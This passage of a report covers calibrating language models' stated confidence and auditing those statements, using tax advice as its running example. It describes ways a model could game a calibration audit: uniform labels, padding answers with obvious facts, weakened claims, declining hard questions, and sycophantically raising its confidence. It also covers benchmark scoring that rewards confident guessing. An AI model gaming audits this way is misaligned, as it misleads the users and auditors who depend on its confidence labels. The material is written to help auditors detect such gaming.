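A high guessing rate can also be partly reasonable under these rules. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering. It should answer whenever its chance is above 50%, the same threshold as "more likely than not". A perfectly calibrated model that followed this policy would still get 40% of the answers it gave at 60% confidence wrong, and each error would raise its guessing rate. The rate alone can't distinguish poor calibration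 from sensible risk-taking, because doing so requires the model's confidence in each answer.

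## Training models to state confidence, and how users respond

Developers can ask a model how confident it is in each answer, correct the confidence it states, or train it to state its confidence more accurately. Much of this work builds on *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022.

### Asking for confidence and correcting it

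Asking a model for its confidence takes the least work, because it leaves the model unchanged. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of prompt that Lin and others had introduced, in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. In one, the model writes a percentage after its answer. In the other, it judges whether its answer is true or false, and the researchers calculate its confidence from the probabilities it gives those two words. If "true" gets 0.6 and "false" gets 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

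Neither prompt worked well for open Llama and Mistral models on questions without answer choices. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a model that imitated human writing perfectly would also imitate people's poor calibration on unfamiliar subjects.

Some prompts are designed to make the model consider alternatives. Wang and Zhang describe one that asks for several possible answers and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that add up to 100%. Another method, *REHEARSE* (2025), has the model play a game that scores its confidence, then shows it a summary of its results. A wrong answer at 99% confidence lowers the displayed score by 187, which makes overconfidence easy to see. The method does not change the model itself, so the model needs the summary in its prompt whenever it answers.

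Developers can also correct the wording after the model has answered. VOCAL, the method of Duan and colleagues, changes the number attached to each hedge, while Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, change the hedge. They treat each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. "Maybe", for example, could be a curve that peaks at 50% and falls towards 0% and 100%.

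The method calculates how much the overall calibration error would change if one phrase replaced another. It then looks for replacements that reduce the error without greatly changing how often each phrase appears. It produces instructions such as "change 30% of 'likely' to 'maybe'". Wang, Lam and colleagues applied the method to radiologists' reports as well as to language models.

When the method replaces "likely" in only some of a model's answers, it selects those answers at random, because the phrase is its only input. If 55% of the "likely" answers were correct before the change, about 55% of those that still say "likely" will be correct afterwards. Total error can fall because fewer answers carry the overconfident phrase, but someone who reads one of the remaining "likely" answers is no better informed.

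### Fine-tuning on past answers

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples, can teach a model to tell which of its "likely" answers are more likely to be right. Kapoor and colleagues graded a model's answers as right or wrong and trained it to predict the grade. A thousand graded answers were enough to beat the methods they compared it with. The training had to change the model itself, because a small add-on that read the unchanged model usually did not work well on new kinds of question. Models could also learn to judge other models' answers, so one system can state the confidence in an answer that another wrote.

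Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, built their training examples from a model's repeated answers to the same question. Suppose the model gives the same answer in eight of ten attempts, and answers with that much agreement are correct 60% of the time. The researchers would train the model to give that answer with a confidence of about 60%. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but it is only necessary for training. Afterwards, the model states its confidence in a single reply.

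Researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested it on new questions from those subjects and from three subjects not used in training. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Test questions | In training? | Discrimination, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | Yes | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.61, 0.04 |
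| School mathematics | Yes | 0.53, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.06 |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.42, 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.18 |
| Medicine | No | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.23, 0.18 |
| Law | No | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.33, 0.20 |

The gains were large on familiar subjects and much smaller elsewhere. On legal questions, the trained model's confidence was still off by 20 percentage points on average, and the improvement in how well its confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones was not statistically significant. Calibration on common misconceptions may have got worse.

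The researchers also trained the model to say which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. This skill did not transfer to stating percentages, or vice versa. Training on both together helped more, with discrimination of 0.66 and a calibration error of 0.15 on legal questions. These results are still far from good enough for a client who has to decide which legal answers to check.

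The training left accuracy about the same because the examples taught the model to repeat its own most common answer. The examples also assigned high confidence to any error the model made every time, a fault that comes from repeated sampling.

*ConfTuner* (2025) uses something closer to a fixed scale. The model chooses from a set list of confidence values, and training penalizes each choice with a version of the Brier score. In theory, the model does best by picking the value closest to its true chance of being correct. If the list ran in steps of ten points, an answer with a 73% chance should get 70%. Models can also be trained to hedge in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 method by Eikema and others, improved the calibration of models' hedging.

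### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Developers often teach reasoning by giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model therefore gets full credit for a lucky guess, and no more credit for admitting it doesn't know than for answering wrongly.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

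reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

*z* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 points on average if it states 60% confidence, but 0.27 if it states 90%.

If a model states its true chance of being right, *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p*². The expected reward is therefore highest for the answer most likely to be correct. A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence avoids the penalty but earns no reward.

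Not every scoring rule has this property. If the penalty were logarithmic, like the one in VOCAL, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn about −0.19 points on average, even if the model stated its confidence correctly. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0, so training would favour the wrong answer. Damani and colleagues therefore require a rule whose penalty has a limit.

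Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that came with background paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, to create uncertainty about it. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness and Brier reward |
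|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Discrimination, similar questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error, similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, other questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Discrimination, other questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Calibration error, other questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier term fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. As with fine-tuning, the improvement shrank on unfamiliar questions, where the average error was still 21 points. Later work has varied the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

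These experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact error rates may not apply to newer ones. But the incentive to guess does not depend on a model's size, and it also affects how companies test and choose their models.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models count only correct answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this keeps models guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Nine of the ten widely used tests the paper reviews gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only a little.

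They propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An answer with a chance *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. At a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is −0.2, so the model should not answer. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, which would move the threshold to 67%.) The understatement penalty in tax law also sets a minimum confidence level for an undisclosed position, though Congress did not derive it from a formula like this.

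A model can follow the rule without stating a probability. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing the model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version published in *Nature*, shows how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions.

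| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost 1 point each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

In the first test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions were to guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower score in the first test therefore came from declining to answer more often, not from knowing less.

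The researchers then tried a simple safeguard on four stronger models. Each model answered twice and responded "I don't know" if the two answers disagreed. The table compares scores when only correct answers counted with scores when the researchers stated in the question that an error would lose 1 point.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with safeguard | Stated penalty, without and with safeguard |
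|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy and raised every score under the penalty. A company that judged it by accuracy would reject it.

The models were overconfident even when the question stated the exact penalty for an error. They usually answered fewer questions as the stated threshold rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

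Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Their scheme also does not allow for an answer such as "I would guess". Stated confidence avoids both problems because each user can apply their own threshold to it.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the two approaches are mathematically linked. An equivalent version of the threshold test gives 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for silence and 0 for an error. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence *q* is above it. The average score is then

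½ + ½ × [*z* − (*q* − *z*)²]

Damani and colleagues used the part in square brackets as the reward. Training on that reward therefore prepares a model for users with every possible threshold. A client who needs 90% confidence before acting and one who needs only 60% can both use the same reply.

### Calibrating the reader's forecast

All these methods score the model's statements, but a reader may understand them differently. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores the reader's conclusions instead. It defines a model as calibrated for a particular reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts after reading the model's text.

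Suppose a doctor reads a model's note on a patient and puts the chance of condition A at 80% and condition B at 20%. The model's notes pass if, across many of them, the conditions that the doctor puts at 80% are present 80% of the time. It doesn't matter whether a note said "80%", "fairly sure" or "probably A, although B is possible".

The training has two steps. First, the model writes many paragraphs on the same subject, and another model merges them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band as the answer and 5% name another, the merged paragraph should give the first with high confidence and mention the second as a slim possibility. Fine-tuning on these merged paragraphs teaches the model to hedge in the first place.

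The second step is reinforcement learning. The researchers take a quiz question with a known answer and turn it into a broad request, such as "Write a paragraph about" the topic. The model writes the paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which is −0.11 if the reader gives that answer 90% and −2.30 if the reader gives it 10%. A confident false paragraph therefore scores very low, and a vague one scores lower than a clear and correct one.

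A logarithmic reward is safe here because it depends on the probability the reader assigns to the true answer, so deliberately giving a wrong answer doesn't increase the model's reward.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way. The resulting model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and similarly accurate, in tests with human readers and with models as readers. The improvement also held for scientific and biomedical questions and for writing biographies.

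This method fits the model's wording to how readers already interpret it, whereas a published scale requires readers to learn the writer's terms. If readers take "likely" to mean 80%, training should teach the model to use the word for answers that have about an 80% chance of being correct. But the guarantee holds only for the reader used in scoring. Because people interpret "likely" so differently, one wording cannot be calibrated for all of them. The model also learned from simulated readers, which may not interpret hedges as people do.

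### How users respond

A hedge helps users only if it leads them to rely less on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose Adams, working alone, would correctly answer 60% of the questions in each half of a set. A model correctly answers 80% of the first half and 40% of the second. If Adams always follows the model, he gets 60% overall, the same as if he ignored it. If the model accurately labels each answer "80%" or "40%", he can follow it on the first half and use his own judgment on the second, which raises his score to 70%. If its hedges made him distrust every answer equally, he would still get 60%.

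Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting on an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes experiments showing that presentation affects both. Explanations can make people rely more on AI without improving their decisions. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim.

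People tend to trust a language model's answers too much when they have no clear signal of its confidence. In a 2025 user study, separate from the fine-tuning experiment, Steyvers and others found that people overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A long tax memorandum from a model could have the same effect on a client.

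Hedges can counter this, depending on their wording. According to Duan and colleagues, a 2024 study of first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" by Kim and others showed that the phrasing changed how much people trusted and relied on the answers. The user study by Kapoor and colleagues also found that confidence estimates influenced how people used a model's answers.

Where the signal appears also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on showing uncertainty for individual words or word fragments, for the relations expressed in an answer, or for the whole answer.

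| Where users saw the uncertainty | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in their own final answer | Checking links or searching the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual words or fragments | Rose | No reduction | No reduction reported |
| Relations | No increase | Fell | Fell |
| Whole answer | No increase reported | Fell | No reduction reported |

Marking uncertainty on individual words made people accept more answers without getting better at finding errors. When relations were marked instead, people said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information, and checked less themselves. Detailed markings can apparently reassure users that someone has already checked the answer. A single rating for the whole answer, which is closest to a tax opinion's confidence level, made people less sure of themselves without either of these reported side effects. That is encouraging for a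 simple scale, but lower confidence is useful only if people's confidence drops more for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Whether users ignore or dislike hedges

A company might object that this training is not worthwhile because users will skip over the hedges or move to a more confident competitor. In the experiments, hedges changed how people relied on answers, which counts against the claim that users ignore them altogether. The experiments do not show that people respond by the right amount. As with published scales, a hedge may well have little effect if its meaning is explained on another page.

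The evidence that people dislike hedges is stronger. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research showing that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Models trained on those ratings can learn to sound sure, which adds to the pressure from accuracy tests. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the study by Kim and others and a 2025 study by Xu and others as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

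The two findings may be consistent. A rater comparing answers is usually unaffected if the confident one is wrong, while someone using the answer for a task has a reason to value a warning. Companies that measure satisfaction only when people read an answer could therefore underestimate the value of good hedges. The word "reliable" also matters, because a model that hedges everything wastes its users' time.

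If some users ignore low confidence, the remaining choice is whether to show them doubtful answers at all. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding such answers may often be better, particularly for people who disregard warnings. Band and colleagues object that withholding them leaves the user with no plausible answers and no idea how likely each is to be right. Similarly, a tax client who never hears of a doubtful but permissible deduction cannot claim it.

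## A confidence scale for AI answers and how to audit it

Nobody appears to have proposed a fixed list of confidence phrases, each with a printed range, that language models could use to tell users how doubtful an answer is. The closest work is the table of 115 phrases that Duan and colleagues compiled from psychological research, with an average of 336 human ratings for each value. The table is a tool for scoring hedges that models have already written, and nobody has offered it to users as a guide to what a model's hedges mean.

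### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The models should be more explicit when they are less sure or when an error could do more harm. They should use conversational language rather than percentages unless a user or developer asks for them.

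The suggested wording does not form a scale. "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" are all examples for the same situation, where the model has a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong. Other phrases, such as "If my sources are correct", show where the doubt comes from and work more like the stated assumptions in a tax opinion.

OpenAI also ranked the possible results. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse a confident error is than the other results, which OpenAI left open. Suppose the five results earn 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.4 points by answering confidently and 0.2 by hedging. Hedging is never the best choice with these points,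 since a confident answer scores higher on average when the chance of being right is above 50%, and giving no answer does when it is below 50%. If a confident error loses 5 points instead of 2, the order stays the same, but hedging becomes the best choice between 50% and 80%.

OpenAI has since changed the Spec at least twice. The August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. On October 29, the company announced a larger revision, built around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty still includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, but that OpenAI has dropped much of its detailed style guidance. That may include the default against percentages. Mowshowitz (2026) compared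 the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with official bodies. It also asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has. The first request concerns calibration and the second faithful hedging. The document treats a deliberately vague answer, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a breach of honesty. Its account of honesty gives no phrase a numerical meaning, but Anthropic allows for more specific guidelines, including ones that help Claude calibrate its answers in specialized fields, and a confidence scale could be one of them.

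Both companies present these documents as aims. Anthropic concedes in the introduction to the online version of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match those aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Spec. Such tests could show that a model hedges when it should, but measuring how often its hedged answers are right would still require a calibration audit.

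### An illustrative scale

The scale below is an illustration based on the evidence about tax opinions and published scales. No developer uses it, and the accompanying authorities and audit results are invented. The claims all concern the company that wants to deduct its settlement payment.

| Phrase and printed range | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (98–100%) | The basic penalty for a substantial understatement is 20% of the underpayment | Authority: section 6662, checked today |
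| Extremely likely (90–98%) | No court has reversed the Tax Court decision that supports the deduction | Fact: a search found no reversal. Assumption: the database is up to date |
| Very likely (75–90%) | The IRS would challenge the deduction if it examined the return | Authority: a revenue ruling on nearly identical facts. Assumption: the examiner notices the deduction |
| More likely than not (50–75%) | The company can prove what the payment was for | Fact: the signed settlement agreement. Assumption: no other document contradicts it |
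| Less likely than not (20–50%) | A court would let the company deduct the whole payment this year | Authorities: a Tax Court decision for, a revenue ruling against. Assumption: no insurer will repay the company |
| Unlikely (0–20%) | The deduction would survive if the company's own court of appeals reversed the Tax Court | Authority: only an argument from unclear wording would remain |

The ranges have no gaps or overlaps, and a probability exactly on a boundary takes the lower level. Each phrase always appears with its range, because readers follow the scale much better that way than when they have to look it up. The scale has three levels above 75% because a useful model should be able to answer many questions with at least that much confidence, and because users need to distinguish an answer that is wrong one time in five from one that is wrong one time in fifty.

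"More likely than not" stops at 75% on this scale but has no upper limit in a tax opinion, so a model writing about tax would have to specify which meaning it is using. A model with no reasonable basis for any figure should write "no estimate" instead of 50% and explain why.

Developers could train the model to estimate a percentage and have ordinary software, rather than the model, choose the matching phrase and range, so that 80% always becomes "very likely (75–90%)". Each phrase would then stand for the same range in every subject, but the model's estimates could still be wrong.

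Some evidence suggests that models could use a six-level scale. Liu and Cohan found that the average confidence behind different hedges tended to cluster around several values in larger models, while smaller models usually had one main cluster. But the clusters were close together, so six levels might be more than some models can distinguish. Asking for hedges also seems to have little effect on accuracy. In tests by Duan and colleagues, models solved school mathematics problems about as accurately when they had to express uncertainty in words.

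### One answer, rewritten

A model might now tell the company that it "may well be able to deduct the settlement, although the rules are complicated and much depends on the circumstances". Nobody could show that answer to be wrong. On the scale, it might read:

> It is less likely than not (20–50%) that a court would let the company deduct the whole payment this year. The settlement agreement you supplied shows that the payment ended a customer's claim. This answer assumes that no insurer will repay the company and that the agreement has no side terms. The wording of the statute and a Tax Court decision on somewhat different facts support the deduction, but a revenue ruling on nearly identical facts, a committee report and a district court decision oppose it. The search covered documents published up to December 1, 2026. The Tax Court decision is under appeal, and if the company's own court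 of appeals reverses it, the deduction would become unlikely (0–20%).

The confidence level applies only to the first sentence. If the company later wins, that counts as one "less likely than not" claim that came true. Claims at this level should come true 20–50% of the time. A reviewer can check the rest immediately, for example by confirming that the revenue ruling exists and that its facts are similar.

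A model could also write a convincing basis that had no effect on the confidence level it gave. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, and an auditor can test this by changing the evidence. In Baker's earlier calculation, the favourable authorities had 10 of 22 points. Removing the revenue ruling's 7 points would give them 10 of 15, or 67%. If the auditor removes the ruling from the model's documents and the model still answers "less likely than not", the ruling probably wasn't part of its real basis.

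### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose a model has labelled thousands of tax answers "very likely (75–90%)". An auditor draws 200 at random, and specialists find that 140 are correct, or 70%. This is below the range, but another random 200 would have given a slightly different share. To allow for this, the auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval:

share correct ± 1.96 × √(share correct × share wrong ÷ number of answers)

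The 95% confidence interval here is 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200), or about 64–76%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95 of 100 audits. This one includes 75%, so the audit has not shown that the model is right less than 75% of the time. A model that was right exactly 75% of the time would score 70% or lower in about 6% of samples of this size.

If the auditor had drawn 400 answers and found 280 correct, the share would still be 70%, but the interval would narrow to about 65.5–74.5%. Because that whole interval is below 75%, the auditor could conclude that the true share falls short of 75%.

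| Correct answers | Share | 95% interval | Result for a 75–90% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 64–76% | Not settled |
| 280 of 400 | 70% | 65.5–74.5% | Overconfident |
| 332 of 400 | 83% | 79–87% | Within the range |
| 380 of 400 | 95% | 93–97% | Underconfident |

The 140 correct answers out of 200 are equally consistent with true shares of 64% and 76%, so the auditor should report that the sample was too small rather than record a pass. Otherwise, a developer could pass every audit by keeping the sample small.

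If a model's true share is 70%, even an audit of 400 answers will detect the shortfall only about six times in ten. To detect it four times in five, the auditor needs about 660 answers. The auditor should fix the number in advance, because someone who can keep adding answers can stop when the result looks good.

The formula assumes that one answer's success tells the auditor nothing about the next. This fails when many users ask about the same doubtful point, just as a hundred copies of one shelter opinion amount to little more than one forecast. If the sample contains groups of *m* related answers, and *r* measures how strongly answers in a group succeed or fail together, from 0 to 1, the sample is worth about

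number of answers ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent answers. With 400 answers in groups of ten and an *r* of 0.3, that is 400 ÷ 3.7, or about 108. The interval around 70% widens to 61–79%, and the shortfall is no longer established. The simplest solution is to draw one answer from each group.

An auditor who checks six levels in each of ten subjects makes 60 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about three will appear to fail by chance, so the auditor should confirm any failure with a new sample.

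### Choosing and grading the answers

The auditor should sample answers the model gave to real users, with names and private details removed. If the developer supplied the questions, it could choose ones the model handles well, and published test questions may have been in the model's training data. To allow sampling from real use, the system has to store each answer with its confidence level, subject, date and model version before anyone knows whether the answer was right. The auditor can then pick answers at random within each level and subject.

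An audit takes much less work when the AI states its confidence in fixed phrases. To study ordinary hedges, Liu and Cohan had another language model find them and checked 300 of its results by hand. An auditor of the illustrative scale could find every stated level with a text search.

Graders should not see the confidence level, since they might be more forgiving of an answer marked "almost certain". Two specialists could grade each answer independently and pass disagreements to a third. A language model could help find sources, but if it grades answers alone, it may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

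Grading errors matter most at the top of the scale. Suppose graders reject 5% of correct answers and accept 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of the answers at a level are correct, the graders will mark 77% as correct, which is still within "very likely". But if 99% are correct, the graders will mark only 94% as correct, and the level will fail "almost certain". Before testing a level that allows at most 2% errors, an auditor has to show that the graders' own error rate is far below 2%.

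Some claims can be checked by looking up the answer, such as the rate of a penalty. Others can be checked later, when a court rules. The auditor can wait for the ruling or use decisions that came out after the model's training ended, as long as the model can't search for them. However, the disputes that courts decide aren't representative of all disputes, so the auditor needs to be as cautious about a model's record on decided cases as about a human adviser's.

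Many questions will never have an answer, so the auditor should set a deadline, separately count those still unanswered, and show how much they could change the result. Suppose 300 of 400 "very likely" claims are settled by the deadline and 240 of those are correct, which is 80%. The share of all 400 that are correct would be 60% if the 100 unsettled claims were all wrong and 85% if they were all right. Specialists can still check the basis of the unsettled claims, but their agreement with a conclusion does not make it correct.

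### Long answers, rare disasters and new versions

A long answer needs a confidence level for its conclusion as well as for its main steps, because a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step it depends on is likely. A memorandum with 40 factual claims, each 95% likely to be right, will contain about two errors on average, whether or not the claims depend on one another. For each sampled memorandum, an auditor can check the conclusion and one supporting claim chosen at random.

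Rare but terrible errors are harder to deal with. A model that gives a million "almost certain" answers can get 20,000 wrong and stay within the range for that label. The audit counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong date in a biography, even though the dose could kill someone.

Auditors therefore need to count severe errors separately and set a much lower limit for them. When a sample contains no severe errors, the highest plausible rate of such errors is about 3 divided by the number of answers. If 150 answers contain none, the rate is probably below 2%, but showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 answers. Auditors can reduce the work by concentrating on medicine and other dangerous subjects. A model that warns of a possible disaster should also give a specific probability, because "unlikely (0–20%)" is too wide a range for small risks.

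An audit result applies only to the subjects it covered. Suppose a model gives 200 legal answers and 200 historical answers that it labels "very likely", and 120 of the legal answers and 180 of the historical ones are correct. The pooled accuracy is 75%, at the edge of the range for that label. But only 60% of the legal answers are correct, and the model's accuracy on history doesn't help a tax client. Since the confidence behind the same hedge can differ greatly between tasks, auditors should publish results by subject.

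New versions cause the same problem over time. OpenAI's release notes list updates to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3 and March 16, 2026, so an auditor who wanted answers from only the March 3 version would have had 13 days to collect them. Sometimes a setting changes while the name stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced the thinking-time setting for one mode of GPT-5.2, then restored it on February 4.

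Auditors could keep a secret set of questions with known answers and run it on every new version within hours. If the results change noticeably, users should see a notice that the old record no longer applies, and the notice should stay up until the auditor has sampled enough live answers. Auditors would need to replace the secret questions regularly, because a developer that sees them can train on them.

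### Questions with no correct answer

If a company asks whether it *should* claim a doubtful deduction, a confidence level would be meaningless because no outcome could prove "yes" correct. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models to present opinions as subjective, not as uncertain. A model can still address the factual parts of the question by giving a confidence level that the deduction would succeed and stating the penalty if it fails. The company can then decide how much risk to take.

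Some other kinds of writing should not have levels either. Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere claims and exempts work such as brainstorming or a persuasive essay a user has requested. If the company asks for the best argument for the deduction, the model should not put a level on each sentence, though it could add its own estimate at the end.

A model might keep hard factual questions out of its record by treating them as matters of opinion. Auditors should therefore also sample answers without a confidence level and count how many contain a factual claim that should have had one.

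### Ways to game the scale

Like Adams with his constant 70%, a model can pass every test described so far and still give users little information. Suppose half of its answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half 65%. If it labels all of them "very likely (75–90%)", 80% will be correct and the level will pass. Accurate labels would be "extremely likely" for the first half and "more likely than not" for the second.

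An auditor who sees only the labels can't tell whether the model could have given more informative ones. One way to find out is to look for differences among answers with the same label, for example by asking each question 20 more times. If the answers that stay the same are right 95% of the time and the others 65%, the model had useful information that its labels didn't reflect. An audit should therefore report the share of correct answers at each level, how often the model uses each level, and discrimination, which is how well the levels separate right answers from wrong ones.

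A model can also raise its score by padding its answers with obvious facts. Suppose 280 of 400 "very likely" answers are correct, or 70%, which is a clear failure. If the model adds 100 obvious facts and labels them "very likely" too, 380 of 500 are correct, or 76%. Auditors can prevent this by scoring only the claim that answers the user's question.

The model can also make that claim so weak that it is almost always true. For example, it could safely rate "A court might allow some deduction in some circumstances" as almost certain. Graders should first decide whether the claim answers the question, and count evasive answers separately.

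A client who hopes for "more likely than not" has a reason to keep asking until it appears, and a model that tends to agree with users may give that answer, much as an adviser might raise a close estimate. OpenAI's 2025 Spec said that the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. An auditor can test this by asking the same question once as a taxpayer who wants the deduction and once as an official who wants to deny it, then checking that the confidence level is the same.

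### Percentages, levels or no answer

A percentage gives more detail than a level, but on average the difference is small. If a model's true chances are spread evenly across a range and a reader uses its midpoint, the Brier score worsens by the square of the range's width, divided by 12. For the 15-point "very likely" range, that is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.002. For the 30-point range below 50%, it is about 0.0075.

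The lost detail matters when a decision depends on a threshold inside the range. Suppose a company can pay a specialist $500 to check an answer. If an error would cost $5,000, checking saves money on average when the chance of error is above 10%, so the company can accept "extremely likely" answers and check "very likely" ones. If an error would cost $3,000, the threshold rises to about 17%. That falls inside the "very likely" range, so the company needs the percentage to decide which of those answers to check.

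The tax example has the same problem. Positions at 45% and 25% are both "less likely than not", but on the usual figures only the second needs disclosure to avoid the understatement penalty. A tax model should also state the tax opinion level or a narrower range. Percentages are also better when another program will use the result or when someone has to combine several estimates.

Levels are better when many people have to follow the same rule. An office can tell its staff to get a second opinion on anything below "extremely likely", and everyone can see which answers need one. Levels also make audits more reliable. If a model spreads 400 answers across 100 percentages, an auditor has about four at each, too few to judge without grouping them. A fixed scale sets the groups in advance, so nobody can choose boundaries that make the model look good. To keep the advantages of both levels and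 percentages, a system can show users the level and store the percentage for anyone who needs it.

Some people don't want to be told straight away how likely something is. Anthropic gives the example of someone with a difficult diagnosis who wants to understand it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. If a model printed a probability range beside every claim, that person couldn't choose when to see the odds.

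Declining to answer is best when the model has no basis for an estimate, or when an error would be severe and the user can't check the answer. It is a poor choice when the user has to decide today anyway. A refusal doesn't help a company with a filing deadline, which could use a rating of "less likely than not (20–50%)" and a list of authorities.

The auditor should also check refusals, because a model could keep a perfect record by answering only easy questions. The auditor can have the model answer a sample of the questions it declined. If 90% of those answers are correct, the model has been declining questions it could usually answer correctly, which its results at the six levels would not show.

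## Who would answer for a wrong confidence level from an AI

An adviser who signs a tax opinion can lose money or a licence for choosing its confidence level carelessly. If an audit showed that an AI's "very likely" answers were right only 60% of the time, nobody would be penalised unless someone was responsible for the labels. A professional or a company might be able to take that responsibility, even if nobody can punish the model itself. If nobody could be penalised, a sceptic could argue that the tax phrases would mean little coming from a model. That argument also assumes that the threat of punishment makes advisers' levels more accurate.

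### Whether punishment improves accuracy

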